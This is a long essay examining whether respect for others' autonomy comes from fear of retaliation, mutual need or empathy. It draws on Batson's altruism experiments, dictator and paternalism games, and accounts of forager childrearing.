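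In *A Second-Personal Approach to the Evolution of Morality*, Isern-Mas and Gomila (2022) distinguish two kinds of moral motivation. One is partial, as when someone helps a friend out of attachment. The other is impartial and leads people to follow a norm whoever is involved. Tomasello derives impartial motivation from interactions between pairs of partners, whereas Isern-Mas and Gomila think it began in the group. In their account, people who deal with one another repeatedly come to expect certain behaviour and get annoyed when they don't get it. If bystanders take their side, the expectation becomes a social norm. Eventually people learn to anticipate the blame and to feel it themselves as guilt.

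This avoids Darwall's circle, because the norm has the group's support from the start. But the same process could make people feel guilty about breaking any rule. Isern-Mas and Gomila discuss honour codes that require people to kill, and think the idea of equal respect for every human being is fairly recent. Their account may explain why norms feel binding, but it needs another reason why a group would have a norm of letting people make their own choices.

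### Beyond the shared task

Joint work gives partners reasons to interfere with each other that strangers don't have. If one hunter drives the deer the wrong way, his partner goes hungry too. Children seem to understand this early. Three-year-olds protest when a partner fails to do his part, with remarks such as "One must pull on the rope." A child who asks an adult's permission to leave their game likewise treats his departure as partly the adult's business.

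It is less clear why respect for him as a hunting partner would stop her from interfering with what he does on his days off. She may see him as her equal and still want him to farm. A rule that everyone must farm treats them equally, as long as she farms too.

Group norms could make this worse. Tomasello describes the whole group as one large collaboration in which being a member is itself a role, so on his view how a person dresses or cooks becomes everyone's concern. The developmental psychologist Melanie Killen worried that this left too little room for people's own decisions. Tomasello replied that individuals always decide for themselves whether to conform. But people can decide not to conform even when everyone else punishes them for it, so his reply doesn't show that the group respects their decisions.

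Some of the research Tomasello reviews suggests that young children care about consent. In one experiment, children protested when someone broke a rule he had agreed to, but not when someone who hadn't agreed to it did the same thing. In another, children were content to get less than others if they had had a say in the division. Yet five-year-olds who invented rules for a game also enforced them on newcomers, who had played no part in making them. All these experiments concerned shared activities, so they don't show whether the children would let someone make a bad choice in his own affairs.

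The stronger neighbour needs a partner, so she has some reason not to take the man's land, since other people might refuse to hunt with a thief. Seeing him as an equal partner better explains why she would respect his claim to the meat they caught together than his claim to land he already had. The four-year-olds who left each other's sweets alone had each worked for their own, so children seem to respect each other's possessions even when they haven't worked together.

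Needing him may make her more inclined to meddle. Scientific American's *The Origins of Human Morality*, also by Tomasello, describes what he calls the logic of interdependence, under which it is in my interest to help ensure your well-being if I depend on you. If she needs the man fit for tomorrow's hunt, she has a reason to stop him drinking tonight and to keep him off the lake in bad weather. Tomasello treats this dependence as a source of sympathy, but it could equally lead to paternalism. The risk that he will take his skills to someone less overbearing holds her back, but only if he is able to leave.

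The account does better at explaining why she would help him on his own terms. If she wants him to come back, she has to offer him something he values, as in an exchange of favours. Working beside him also gives her a reason to learn what he is trying to do, because a hunter who notices that her partner needs a spear is more useful than one who brings him firewood. But this reason lasts only while she needs him. If she trained dogs to drive the deer, she could stop asking what he wanted, unless by then she had come to care about it.

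## Empathy and understanding what another wants

A hunter with trained dogs no longer needs the man by the lake. If she still asks him what he wants, she probably cares about the answer. Many biologists and psychologists think this kind of concern began with parents and their young. In that case it never depended on equality, because a baby can't retaliate or find another parent.

### Concern for the helpless

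Young mammals die without milk and warmth, so parents who noticed and responded to their distress left more descendants. *Caring animals and care ethics* (2022) quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal's conclusion that empathy is "probably as old as mammals and birds". *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* (2014) explains that the brain circuits that make a mother rat approach her pups can also lead animals without young to retrieve and protect unrelated pups. The psychologist Stephanie Preston connects this behavior with human helping, and thinks that people who run into burning buildings to save strangers may be acting on something similar.

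The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy suggests that human concern spread beyond people's own children partly because early human mothers relied on grandmothers, older children and others to help feed and carry their infants. In her account, infants who could read these helpers' moods and win them over got more care, so shared childcare would also have favoured an ability to understand other minds. But here the infants, who are the weaker party, have to understand the stronger helpers.

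Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, traces even concern for strangers to parental feeling. If that is right, people should feel more concern for strangers who resemble their children than for strangers who resemble themselves. To test this, Batson and colleagues asked women at the University of Kansas to read an article about a volunteer helping Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. In different versions, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt less concern for her (4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7) than for the child (5.42), the dog (5.22) or the puppy (4.84).

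This counts against the idea that people feel empathy only for those like themselves. It is weaker evidence that empathy has a parental origin, because the puppy should then have moved readers more than the grown dog, and it did not. Readers may also have thought that a student was better able to look after herself.

De Waal likes Batson's idea that concern for others began with care for infants, but argues that it would have extended to unrelated adults only if that also brought some advantage. Batson thinks it is enough that selection did not act strongly against it. If most of the people early humans met were relatives or possible partners, feeling concern for everyone would have put them at little disadvantage. Mutual need would then help explain why concern extended to strangers.

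### Help without reward

People might help others only to stop feeling upset themselves. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave after two rounds, while others had to watch all ten. Students who only wanted to stop feeling upset should have left when they could.

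Students who had learned that Elaine's attitudes were unlike their own behaved in roughly that way. Only 18 per cent took her place if they could leave, compared with 64 per cent if they had to stay. But among students who thought she shared their attitudes, and so presumably felt more for her, 91 per cent took her place even though they could leave. Each group had only 11 students. The experiment's use of similarity to raise concern is also a little awkward for Batson's later view.

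The students might have helped because they didn't want to look callous. In a later experiment, Batson and others led people to believe that nobody, not even the person in need, would ever know if they refused. Those who reported more empathy still offered more help. In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw judged that such experiments gave "impressive support" to the hypothesis that empathic concern makes people want to help others for the others' sake.

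De Waal doubts that the motive for helping is purely altruistic, because he thinks empathy makes another's situation partly one's own. Batson answers that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings for them to share. On either view, people help those who can do nothing for them, and rough equality between people does not explain why.

### Whose idea of the good

Looking after infants is poor training in deference, because caregivers don't ask a baby's permission before doing things like bathing it. Of the versions of Kayla in Batson's experiment, the student was the only one most readers would have trusted to run her own life, and they felt the least concern for her.

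Parents hand over decisions as children grow, and Batson describes human parental care as unusually flexible and concerned with the future. A father who wants his son to manage alone someday has to let him make some mistakes, but he is still judging what will be good for the boy. The parents in Darwall's example could have raised their daughter this way and still pressed her to eat broccoli in middle age.

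Batson distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how you would feel in that person's situation. In a 1997 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students heard an interview with Katie Banks, who was bringing up her younger brother and sister after their parents died. Those who imagined how Katie felt were mainly concerned for her. Those who imagined themselves in her place also felt concern, but were more upset on their own account. The psychologist Eric Stocks, commenting on Batson's essay, writes that this personal distress leads people to help only if they have no easier way to get rid of it.

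Imagining yourself in someone's place can also lead you to give them the wrong thing. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, calls this the Cherry Pie Problem. If you love cherry pie and your guest hates it, you will choose the wrong dessert by asking what you would want. You could also imagine having the guest's tastes, but you would need to know them already, so the imagining would add nothing. The woman by the lake makes the same mistake if she pictures herself fishing on a cold morning, hates the thought, and concludes that the man needs a farm.

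Schwitzgebel prefers an approach from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, which starts from concern for people close to us. If I want something for my sister, and a stranger is like her in the relevant ways, I should want it for the stranger too. This avoids modelling everyone on oneself, but it extends whatever we want for our relatives, including things they don't want for themselves. A woman who wishes her brother would give up fishing, though he wants to continue, might come to wish the same for every fisherman on the lake.

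Imagining how the other person feels works better, though the helper still decides how much help to give. In *Empathy and Helping*, Sibicky, Schroeder and Dovidio (1995) presented 84 participants with a person who was struggling with anagrams and asking for hints. They told some participants to imagine the person's feelings and the rest just to observe, and warned half of all participants that too many hints could do harm in the long run. The warning made no difference to the observers, but it led those who imagined the person's feelings to give fewer hints.

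Batson cites this result as evidence that empathic people want to do good, rather than just to enjoy having helped. But the person had asked for the hints, and empathy made people more willing to withhold them for that person's own good. Someone who deferred to the person's wishes would have wanted to pass on the warning and let the person decide.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, suggests that wanting approval is what usually stops people from such meddling. What Byrnes calls *sympathy reward* makes us feel good when friends seem happy and bad when they suffer. *Approval reward* makes us feel good when friends, or people we admire, think well of us. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would push us to slip a cure for sadness into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes.

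If so, the man by the lake has some protection even though he can't retaliate. As long as his neighbour sees him as a friend, his anger will bother her. This is close to Limongi's reading of Hume, on which any creature that lives among people can make them feel its resentment. Byrnes also thinks that just imagining someone's reaction can be rewarding or unpleasant, so imagining his anger might restrain her even if he would never find out. But much depends on what the people around her approve of. If they admire people who take charge of others, wanting their approval would lead her to meddle more.

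### Knowing what he wants

To bring a man a boat rather than a plough, a helper has to realise that he wants to fish, even though she would hate it. Without this ability, called theory of mind, she could help him on his own terms only by luck. Scientific American's *Children Anticipate What Others Want, But Great Apes Don't* reports that five- to eleven-year-olds from three countries considered an adult's taste in food when choosing their own food, while apes did not.

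But understanding what people want doesn't make anyone kind. De Waal cites the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who understood what others wanted well enough to exploit them. Batson mentions chess players and negotiators, who take their opponents' point of view to beat them. Seeing things from someone's position can also produce contempt. The stronger neighbour may decide that she would have coped with one bad season on the lake, and think less of him for complaining.

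A person may also understand exactly what another wants and still doubt that the other is fit to decide. Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, studied this judgement of others' "mental capacity" in nine experiments. They used the term to mean mainly self-control, planning and rational thought. They compared paternalistic help, such as food parcels or bans, with help that leaves people more choice, such as cash or information.

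| Experiment | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 Americans rated the mental capacity of poor people in Kenya and Uganda, then divided 25 cents among themselves, a charity giving cash and a charity giving goods | Those who gave higher ratings gave more to the cash charity (*r* = .27) |
| **2** | 202 Americans read the same statistics about an unnamed country, worded to make its people seem capable ("86% literate") or incapable ("14% illiterate"), then divided 25 cents | The cash charity got about 2 cents more than the goods charity after the first wording, and 1 cent less after the second |
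| **3** | 518 museum visitors in Chicago heard about poor people who were smart and ambitious, or illiterate and resigned, then voted on which charity should get $1,000 | 46.3% voted for cash after the first description and 37.5% after the second |
| **4a** | 162 Americans chose between stricter and looser policies on five matters, either for themselves or, as an imaginary governor, for the average citizen | They chose 1.77 strict policies for themselves and 2.36 for the citizen |
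| **4b** | 98 Americans chose for both themselves and the average citizen, without playing governor | 1.58 for themselves and 2.58 for the citizen (*d* = 0.61) |
| **5a** | 288 employees chose six policies for themselves, for an employee in another division, or for a child of middle-school age | 1.69 for themselves, 2.33 for the other employee and 3.89 for the child |
| **5b** | 150 University of Chicago students chose seven policies for themselves, for students at another university and for children | 3.28 for themselves, 3.57 for the other students and 5.09 for the children |
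| **6** | 171 people rated how well strict diet policies would work for them, just before or just after Thanksgiving dinner | 3.50 out of 7 before and 3.99 after (*d* = 0.33) |
| **7** | 210 Americans read about two refugee families, one of which received cash and the other food and shelter | They thought the family that received goods less mentally capable (*d* = 0.51) |

The second experiment is the best controlled because both groups had the same facts. Descriptions of greater need raised the total people gave from about 7 cents to 10, but didn't significantly change which kind of charity they chose. Still, the effect of mental capacity was only 3 cents. In the museum, the ambitious people wanted to build businesses and the resigned ones wanted food and medicine, so visitors may just have matched the help to the need.

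Experiment 4b bears most directly on equality. The gap remained when nobody played governor, so it can't be entirely due to that role making people feel powerful. Such a feeling might have mattered because, as the psychologist Arie Nadler had argued, high-status groups preserve their position by giving help that keeps others dependent. Beliefs about mental capacity did not significantly account for the gap in 4b or 5b.

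Some of the other results have more than one possible explanation. One of the strict policies was a ban on certain guns, which people might want for the average citizen because they are afraid of being shot. After Thanksgiving, ratings rose by 0.49 points for the strict policies and by 0.37 points for policies that left people free to choose, such as calorie counts. The second increase was not statistically significant, but it was close enough in size to the first that the dinner may have made any help with dieting look better.

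The participants mostly judged what would work, rather than who had the right to decide. Groll's doctor also needs to know whether Bob is competent, but once Bob passes that threshold, his refusal settles the matter. The participants seem to have treated competence as a matter of degree, and allowed more choice to people they expected to choose better.

Judgements of competence also depend partly on power. If people who receive goods instead of cash look less capable, then controlling people can make them seem to need control. Schroeder and colleagues mention an 1868 American court case that listed married women alongside "idiots" and minors as people incapable of making decisions. A wife who had never been allowed to manage money would have had little chance to show that she could.

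### Novels and self-government

Concern alone seems to make people care more readily about others' feelings than about their choices. The historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that eighteenth-century readers learned to connect the two through novels. She wanted to explain why Americans in 1776 and the French in 1789 could declare equal rights obvious when most Europeans had long taken inequality for granted.

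Hunt points to three novels written as letters that had moved readers across Europe in the preceding decades: Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48), and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). Pamela is a servant who resists her master's advances. Clarissa refuses to marry the man her family has picked for her. Their letters let readers follow their thoughts, so gentlemen could identify with a maid. Readers also felt for these women because others would not let them decide for themselves, so forcing Clarissa to marry a nicer man would hardly have helped her.

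Hunt argues that human rights required both empathy and a belief that other people are separate individuals who can govern themselves. Hunt connects the growth of both with the campaigns against judicial torture in the 1760s, as people came to see a person's body as belonging to that person.

The main evidence that novels played a role is their timing, but much else happened in those decades. Philosophers had been writing about natural rights for more than a century, and religious minorities had their own reasons to demand freedom of conscience. Many people who supported rights had never read Richardson. Readers could also feel sympathy without acting on it. Thomas Jefferson recommended fiction as exercise for the moral feelings but owned hundreds of slaves, and Rousseau wrote in *Emile* that girls should be educated to please men.

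Experiments on fiction only modestly support Hunt's argument. In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. The effect did not appear in later, larger studies. But Hunt had in mind hundreds of pages and years of reading, which experimenters can't easily reproduce in a laboratory.

Novels came too late to explain where respect for choice began. The Paliyans thought it disrespectful to boss anyone, and they didn't learn this from novels. Hunt's account more plausibly explains how people extended respect to servants and wives, who had little power to demand it.

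### Making another's wishes one's own

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala (2023) describes a simpler way that people might come to care about each other's choices. Sotala asks whether artificial intelligence could learn kindness, but the hypothesis is about people. Sotala first observes that people constantly predict what others want. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has some idea of what the other would agree to.

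Sotala thinks that the only thing caring about someone adds to this ability is that the thought of the person getting what they want becomes pleasant in itself. Sotala had no interest in dolls but enjoyed telling a friend who collected them about ones she might like. Sotala would want to know if she lost interest, so as to stop. Similarly, a firmly monogamous person might want a friend to keep having several partners because that suits the friend.

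This account describes helping on another's terms better than parental care does. It can also explain why people sometimes refrain from meddling. If the man by the lake wants to run his own life more than he wants a good harvest, a neighbour who understands his wishes accurately will know this. She could not give him what he wants by choosing for him, even if she chose well.

One objection is that the hypothesis depends almost entirely on the added pleasure. In Sotala's own example, a despot and a servant can also carry a table together, each predicting what the other will do, while the servant takes the longer walk. One reader of the essay pointed out that narcissists may understand people very well without caring about them, and others said something similar about psychopaths. The hypothesis therefore still needs an explanation of where the pleasure comes from.

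Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy requires almost nothing beyond ordinary reward learning. Animals learn to predict which situations will be good or bad for them, and these predictions extend to similar situations involving others. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* (2019) similarly suggests that an animal that uses its own brain circuits to understand another may sometimes help it by mistake.

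But mistakes of this kind should disappear with learning. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, someone objected that if I watch you eat chocolate and my brain predicts a reward, no chocolate arrives. My brain should gradually learn to tell your chocolate from mine. The reply was that the brain may have a further mechanism that supplies a real reward when the other person is a friend. That would solve the problem, but natural selection would have had to favour such a mechanism, perhaps for the sake of children or partners. (Nate Soares also doubts that empathy comes free, and thinks it depends on peculiarities of human minds.)

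Differences in power are also a problem for Sotala's hypothesis. A comment headed *I expected quite different argument for empathy* observes that failing to simulate someone does you almost no harm if that person has no power. A servant has to know a despot's moods, but the despot can get by with only a vague idea of the servant's. If people care about the wishes they simulate, they will tend to care more about the wishes of powerful people.

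Sotala thinks that power corrupts people because it triggers separate drives to exploit it, so a mind without those drives might stay kind. One of the essay's readers replied that no such drives are needed, because people just stop bothering with others' wishes once they no longer need their cooperation, like customers who are rude to waiters. Both explanations fit the rude customers.

Someone who wants other people's wishes fulfilled might also change those wishes. Another of Sotala's readers raised this worry about very powerful minds, but it also applies to the lake example. The stronger neighbour could spend a winter persuading the man to love turnips, and then give him a field. Sotala replied that people usually also want their preferences to keep developing. That is probably true, but this wish protects the man only if she notices it and gives it enough weight.

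Even then, she may just weigh his wishes against everyone else's. She would then be considering how much he minds being overruled, but not the claim to decide for himself that Darwall thinks he has.

### A weak man and a foolish one

Empathy gives the stronger neighbour a reason not to take the man's land, because losing it would make him miserable. But her concern for others can outweigh that reason. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, people could move a sick girl up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (2015) lists similar results, including one in which people gave more money to someone they felt for at the expense of their whole group. Empathy might likewise lead the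 neighbour to take a strip of the man's land for a hungrier family. Under the bourgeois rule, she would leave the land to its owner however hungry the family was.

Concern for others also depends on whether people see them as members of their own group. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reports two experiments in which empathy increased people's willingness to help group members more than their willingness to help outsiders. The difference appeared even when the researchers had created the groups in the laboratory.

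Empathy protects people least reliably against meddling. Suppose a man wants to fish for his food, and a woman who cares about him fears he will catch too little. The more she cares whether he eats, the more his fishing will worry her, and the more she may want to stop him. Knowing how much he wants to fish will help restrain her, unless she also thinks he has poor judgment.

If retaliation and partner choice explain respect for autonomy, a person's foolishness should matter little. We should expect people to leave a powerful fool alone and push around a shrewd man who has no allies. If empathy and understanding explain it, people will be tempted to steer the fool whenever they can do so without being noticed, and will be readier to let the shrewd man make his own decisions, even though he is weak.

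What she knows about him should also matter. Suppose she reads in his diary about his plans for a bigger boat. He has gained no power over her, so she has no new reason to fear retaliation. But she might become more willing to let him fish, much as the museum visitors became a little more willing to give poor people cash after hearing about their ambitions.

We should expect people with little empathy to respect those who can retaliate and hardly anyone else. The libertarians in Iyer's survey had low empathy but valued liberty highly, so they seem to contradict this prediction, though only in their stated principles.

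The accounts differ most over a man who is both weak and alone. Mutual need and fear of retaliation give her no reason to spare him anything, whereas empathy gives her a reason to help him and perhaps to let him fish. But empathy can also give her a reason to look away, because, as Byrnes points out, people who find another's suffering unpleasant can relieve their discomfort by not thinking about it or by deciding that the sufferer is fine. She might take a different path home to avoid his house, whereas she would probably keep an eye on him if he could burn down her boathouse.

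## How people treat those who cannot retaliate

Hume imagined creatures too weak to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Economists can briefly create a similar imbalance by pairing anonymous strangers and giving one of them all the power. The explanations of respect make different predictions when the weaker party can neither punish the stronger one nor leave.

| If respect comes from | Will she take what is his? | Will she meddle for his good? | Will she help on his terms? |
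|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of retaliation** | Yes, whenever she wants it | Yes, if she cares how he does | She has no reason to |
| **Need for a willing partner** | Yes, unless it spoils his work | Yes, if it makes him more useful | Only if force won't get her what she needs |
| **Empathic concern and theory of mind** | Less, the more she feels for him | Often, if she thinks he chooses badly | Yes, as far as she knows what he wants |

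None of the three explanations would easily account for someone who cares about another person, thinks he is choosing badly, could safely stop him, and still lets him go ahead.

### Dividing ten dollars

In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In a *dictator game*, the other player can't refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared the two in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* and found that the results differed significantly when they paid people real money, so a taste for fairness could not fully explain generous offers. In meta-analyses, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) put the average ultimatum offer at 40 per cent of the money, and Christoph Engel (2011) put the average dictator's gift at 28 per cent. On these figures, fear of refusal accounts for about 12 of the 40 percentage points,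 though the experiments differed in other ways too.

The remaining 28 per cent is hard to explain by fear or need. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that in the $10 version of Forsythe's dictator game, 79 per cent of dictators left something and 20 per cent left half. But dictators may have worried about the experimenter's opinion. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues kept even the experimenter from knowing who had left what, two thirds left nothing. Bolton and colleagues directly tested whether being watched affects giving and found no effect. They suspect that some experiments produce much more giving than others because their written instructions differ.

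They also doubt that the gifts are acts of kindness towards a particular person. Dictators with several recipients made little effort to treat them equally, which suggests that each dictator was following a personal rule about how much to give away. But learning about the recipient seems to matter. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see their recipients and hear something about them, the average gift rose to about half the money.

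Bolton and Zwick had earlier given recipients a way to protest that did no damage. In their *impunity game*, one player chose between splitting $4 equally and taking the larger part. The other could turn down an unequal share, but this cost the first player nothing. The chance to protest did not make first players more generous, and by the last five of ten rounds all of them were taking the larger part. In games where a refusal left both players with nothing, only 30 per cent ended with the other player accepting an unequal split. The contrast with ordinary dictator games comes partly from the repeated rounds, since Bolton and colleagues found that people decide how much to give over a whole session.

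Most dictator games only allow giving, so they can't show whether people would take from someone powerless. John List (2007) added the option to take up to $5 from the other person. The share of dictators who gave something fell from 71 per cent to 10 per cent, and more than 60 per cent took. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and confirmed that the option to take makes a significant difference, which Engel had missed.

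List then had both players earn their money first. Now about two thirds neither gave nor took, and only 28 per cent took anything, although the victims were as helpless as before. In the bourgeois model, an intruder who is certain to win should always attack, so the model doesn't explain why these players held back. Empathy doesn't easily explain it either, because losing $5 leaves the victim $5 poorer whether or not he worked for it. The players look more like the children who left an absent partner's sweets alone, except that they were adults and would never meet the owner.

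This is decent evidence that people hold back from taking what belongs to someone who can't defend it. It doesn't show that they defer to other people's decisions, because however much a dictator leaves, he neither lets the other person decide anything nor interferes with their plans. Frank Marlowe found that Hadza dictators left only about a fifth of the money, although the Hadza are about as unwilling to boss one another around as any people on record.

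Generous people can also be paternalistic. Fredrik Jacobsson and colleagues (2007) had Swedish students divide money with smokers who had diabetes and could do nothing for them in return. The students gave more when the gift was nicotine patches, and most of those who could choose between patches and cash gave patches.

### Removing a stranger's options

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied interference in other people's choices. In Cologne in 2018, they gave 303 people the role of "choice architect" for a stranger, the "chooser", who would come to the laboratory later. The architect saw menus of three payment options. One menu offered the chooser €15 in six months; €2 at once and €12 later; or €4 at once and €2 later. The architect could remove one or two options, or leave all three and advise against some. The architect gained nothing from any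 of these actions, and the chooser had no way to respond.

Architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. About 45 per cent consistently imposed a minimum level of patience, while 38 per cent never removed an option.

Most of those who interfered meant well. When they had removed an option, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser 65 per cent of the time. They said it was worse 26 per cent of the time, which may reflect carelessness or a little spite. One wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself." When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week, so that no cash was immediate, architects interfered just as much. They therefore seem to have disapproved of impatience as such, rather than guarding the chooser against the pull of immediate cash, as many economists would expect.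 In Dworkin's terms, this is strong paternalism, because they were overruling the chooser's ends.

In another version of the task, the architects had nothing to disapprove of. The choice was between euros and tokens that the chooser could cash in that day, at a rate only he knew. The share of rounds in which architects removed an option and called it helpful fell from 26 per cent to 12 per cent, so people were not interfering mainly for the pleasure of control.

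The architects relied heavily on their own tastes. Among those who ever removed options, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less at once than the least patient did, out of a possible €5. Architects also tended to assume that choosers were like them. Patient architects therefore expected their restrictions to affect hardly anyone, and 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many choosers they were overruling, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. The host in Schwitzgebel's cherry pie example makes the same assumption about other people's tastes, but these architects also removed the alternatives.

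Architects restricted impatient choosers less when the choosers said they were happy with their decisions than when they said they often regretted them. This fits the empathy account, since architects had no reason to fear the happy choosers. But many architects still restricted choosers who were content to be impatient.

The architects who never removed an option tell us more about deference. At the end of the session, when everyone had to pick a single option for a chooser, they picked options about as patient as everyone else's. They had also advised against impatient options about as often. So they had similar opinions about what was good for the chooser but did not impose them. One explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." The stronger neighbour would be doing the same if she told the man that farming was better and then helped him launch his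 boat.

Other architects may have left the menu alone because they didn't know enough about the chooser, in which case they were still trying to help him. Another explanation was "The more options, the better." In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) removed the uncertainty about the chooser. They recruited 8,004 people, chosen to resemble the American population, and matched each with a worker who was about to choose between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. They told participants that the worker would pick the gamble because he was mistaken about the odds, and would prefer the $4 if he understood them.

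Half of the participants could remove the worker's choice and give him the $4. Only 34 per cent of them did so when he had miscalculated the odds, and 30 per cent when someone had misinformed him. The other half could tell him the true odds and let him choose, and 86 to 88 per cent did. Both interventions would get the worker what he really preferred.

The first group probably wasn't indifferent, since nearly everyone in the second group was willing to help when helping left the decision with the worker. But some people may have thought he would be better off with the gamble, which is worth $5 on average. In a second study, Bartling and colleagues therefore made some participants pick one of the payments for him. About 70 per cent picked the safe one, but only about a third of those who could take away his choice did so. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of Americans want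 others to get what they prefer but won't remove their choice to bring it about, and that 53 per cent judge an intervention only by whether it makes the person better off. A third of this second group disagreed with the worker about what would make him better off.

Perhaps a third of people behave in a way that none of the three accounts predicts. They cared about the worker, knew he was about to make a mistake, could have prevented it at no risk, and did not. An empathy theorist could reply that the worker might have minded losing his choice more than losing the $4. That is possible, but people would have to care a lot about the feelings of a stranger they knew almost nothing about. The low stakes are a more serious limitation, because many of the same people might have stepped in if the worker had stood to lose his house instead of $4.

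More recent experiments mostly confirm this pattern. In *Paternalistic interventions*, Bartling and Srinivasan (2025) again found, with a large American sample, that people were more willing to inform others than to restrict them, and more willing to do either when the others seemed prone to error. Recipients were more willing to accept interference if they could refuse it. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), Brütt and Ernst report that people leave others freer when those others know more. These results fit the prediction that people steer those they think foolish, whether or not they have anything to fear from them.

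The norm against bossing described earlier would protect a weak man only if others saw him as one of themselves. Brütt and Ernst (2025) partly tested this in *Far from free*. They repeated the Cologne task with 600 Americans, who each named the four traits most central to their identity, such as religion or politics. Each participant could then remove options for one chooser who shared most of these traits and for another who shared few. Participants removed 24 per cent of the options on average, whether or not the chooser was similar to them. But they relied more on what they thought the chooser would want when the chooser was similar, and more on their own tastes when the chooser was not. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to think that a restriction would benefit a dissimilar chooser than a similar one.

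Brütt and Ernst identify a group of 127 people who restricted outsiders much more than they restricted people like themselves, and another of 149 who did the reverse. These groups are hard to interpret because each person made only four decisions for each chooser, so sorting people by their answers would produce some such groups by chance.

Some people seem to hold back from intervening because of what others might think. In *Paternalism in Groups* (2023), people who would have restricted a stranger when deciding alone often avoided proposing the restriction to a group. This is roughly what one would expect if they thought bossing others around looks bad, and it fits both the norm described earlier and Byrnes's suggestion that people want approval. It also suggests that people would show less restraint in private.

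The norm seems to vary between countries as well. *Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries. People generally preferred gentle interventions to forceful ones, and the gap was wider in places with more economic security and a stronger democratic tradition. This is consistent with people learning respect by living among equals, but the comparison can't establish that, because rich democracies differ from other countries in too many other ways. People with secure incomes may also just worry less about what a stranger's mistakes will lead to.

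People also judge interference differently when they would be its targets. *Free to choose or free to lose* combines a Danish survey with records of people's behavior and data from nine Western democracies. People whose habits a policy would restrict opposed it more than others did. Ambuehl and colleagues found something similar in Cologne, where light drinkers were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes elsewhere than heavy drinkers were. Both results support the earlier point that disliking being controlled is much more common than refraining from controlling others.

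### Forager children

A toddler can't win a fight with an adult or move to another camp. If respect depended on rough equality, adults should control small children more than anyone else, and in many societies they do. But the anthropologist Barry Hewlett, who began studying the Aka of the Central African rainforest in the 1970s, reports that they think it wrong to tell anyone, including a child, what to do. For example, they let an infant play with a machete if it wants to.

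Hewlett, Hillary Fouts and Michael Lamb also studied weaning among the Bofi, who include farmers and foragers living near each other and speaking the same language. The farming mothers stopped nursing abruptly, and some painted their nipples with red nail polish to look like a wound. The foragers mostly let children nurse until the children lost interest.

Adam Boyette and Sheina Lew-Levy (2020) found that BaYaka forager children in the Republic of the Congo often ignored adults' requests to do chores, at about the same rate at every age. Adults found this irritating, but they defended the children's right to refuse and remembered refusing chores themselves. Children are still expected to share food, however, and an earlier review of studies of forager childhood by Lew-Levy and colleagues found that adults actively teach them to share.

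These parents let someone weaker make decisions that the parents could easily make themselves, despite some inconvenience and occasional danger. Fear can't be the reason, and need is a poor explanation because a child who won't fetch water is not much use as a partner. Affection doesn't explain it well either, since the Bofi farmers presumably love their children as much as the foragers do but give them less freedom.

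Parents may be preparing children for the lives they will lead. In 1959, Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared about a hundred societies and found that those with large stores of food, such as herders and farmers, pressed children to be obedient, while hunters and fishers encouraged them to be self-reliant. Obedience matters in herding because the herd suffers if a boy wanders off, while hunters have to make their own decisions. If Aka parents hold back for this reason, their restraint is beneficence, because they are acting for the child's good as they see it. This seems to explain the machete better than the chores, because an adult who defends a child's right to say no is talking about who gets to decide rather than what is good for the child.

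Hewlett reports that if an Aka parent hits an infant, the other parent may consider it grounds for divorce. The infant therefore has an ally who can retaliate or leave. An account based on power can explain why a particular mother doesn't hit her infant, but it still has to explain why the father takes offence on behalf of someone who can't do anything for him. Kinship explains his anger at her hitting the infant better than it would explain anger at her giving the infant an order.

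### Warmth with control

Affection for weaker parties often comes with considerable control over them. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske (1996) used the term *benevolent sexism* for the view that women are pure and precious and that men should cherish and protect them. People who hold this view tend to feel warmly towards women. But in a 19-country study by Glick, Fiske and others (2000), men's benevolent sexism was higher in countries where hostility to women was higher, and where women had less power and income.

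The protection can include restrictions. Miguel Moya and colleagues (2007) found that Spanish women who scored high on benevolent sexism were more willing than others to accept limits from a husband who said he was protecting them. This is consistent with the idea that concern for someone's safety does little to make people respect her decisions, which Batson's experiments and Darwall's broccoli example also suggest.

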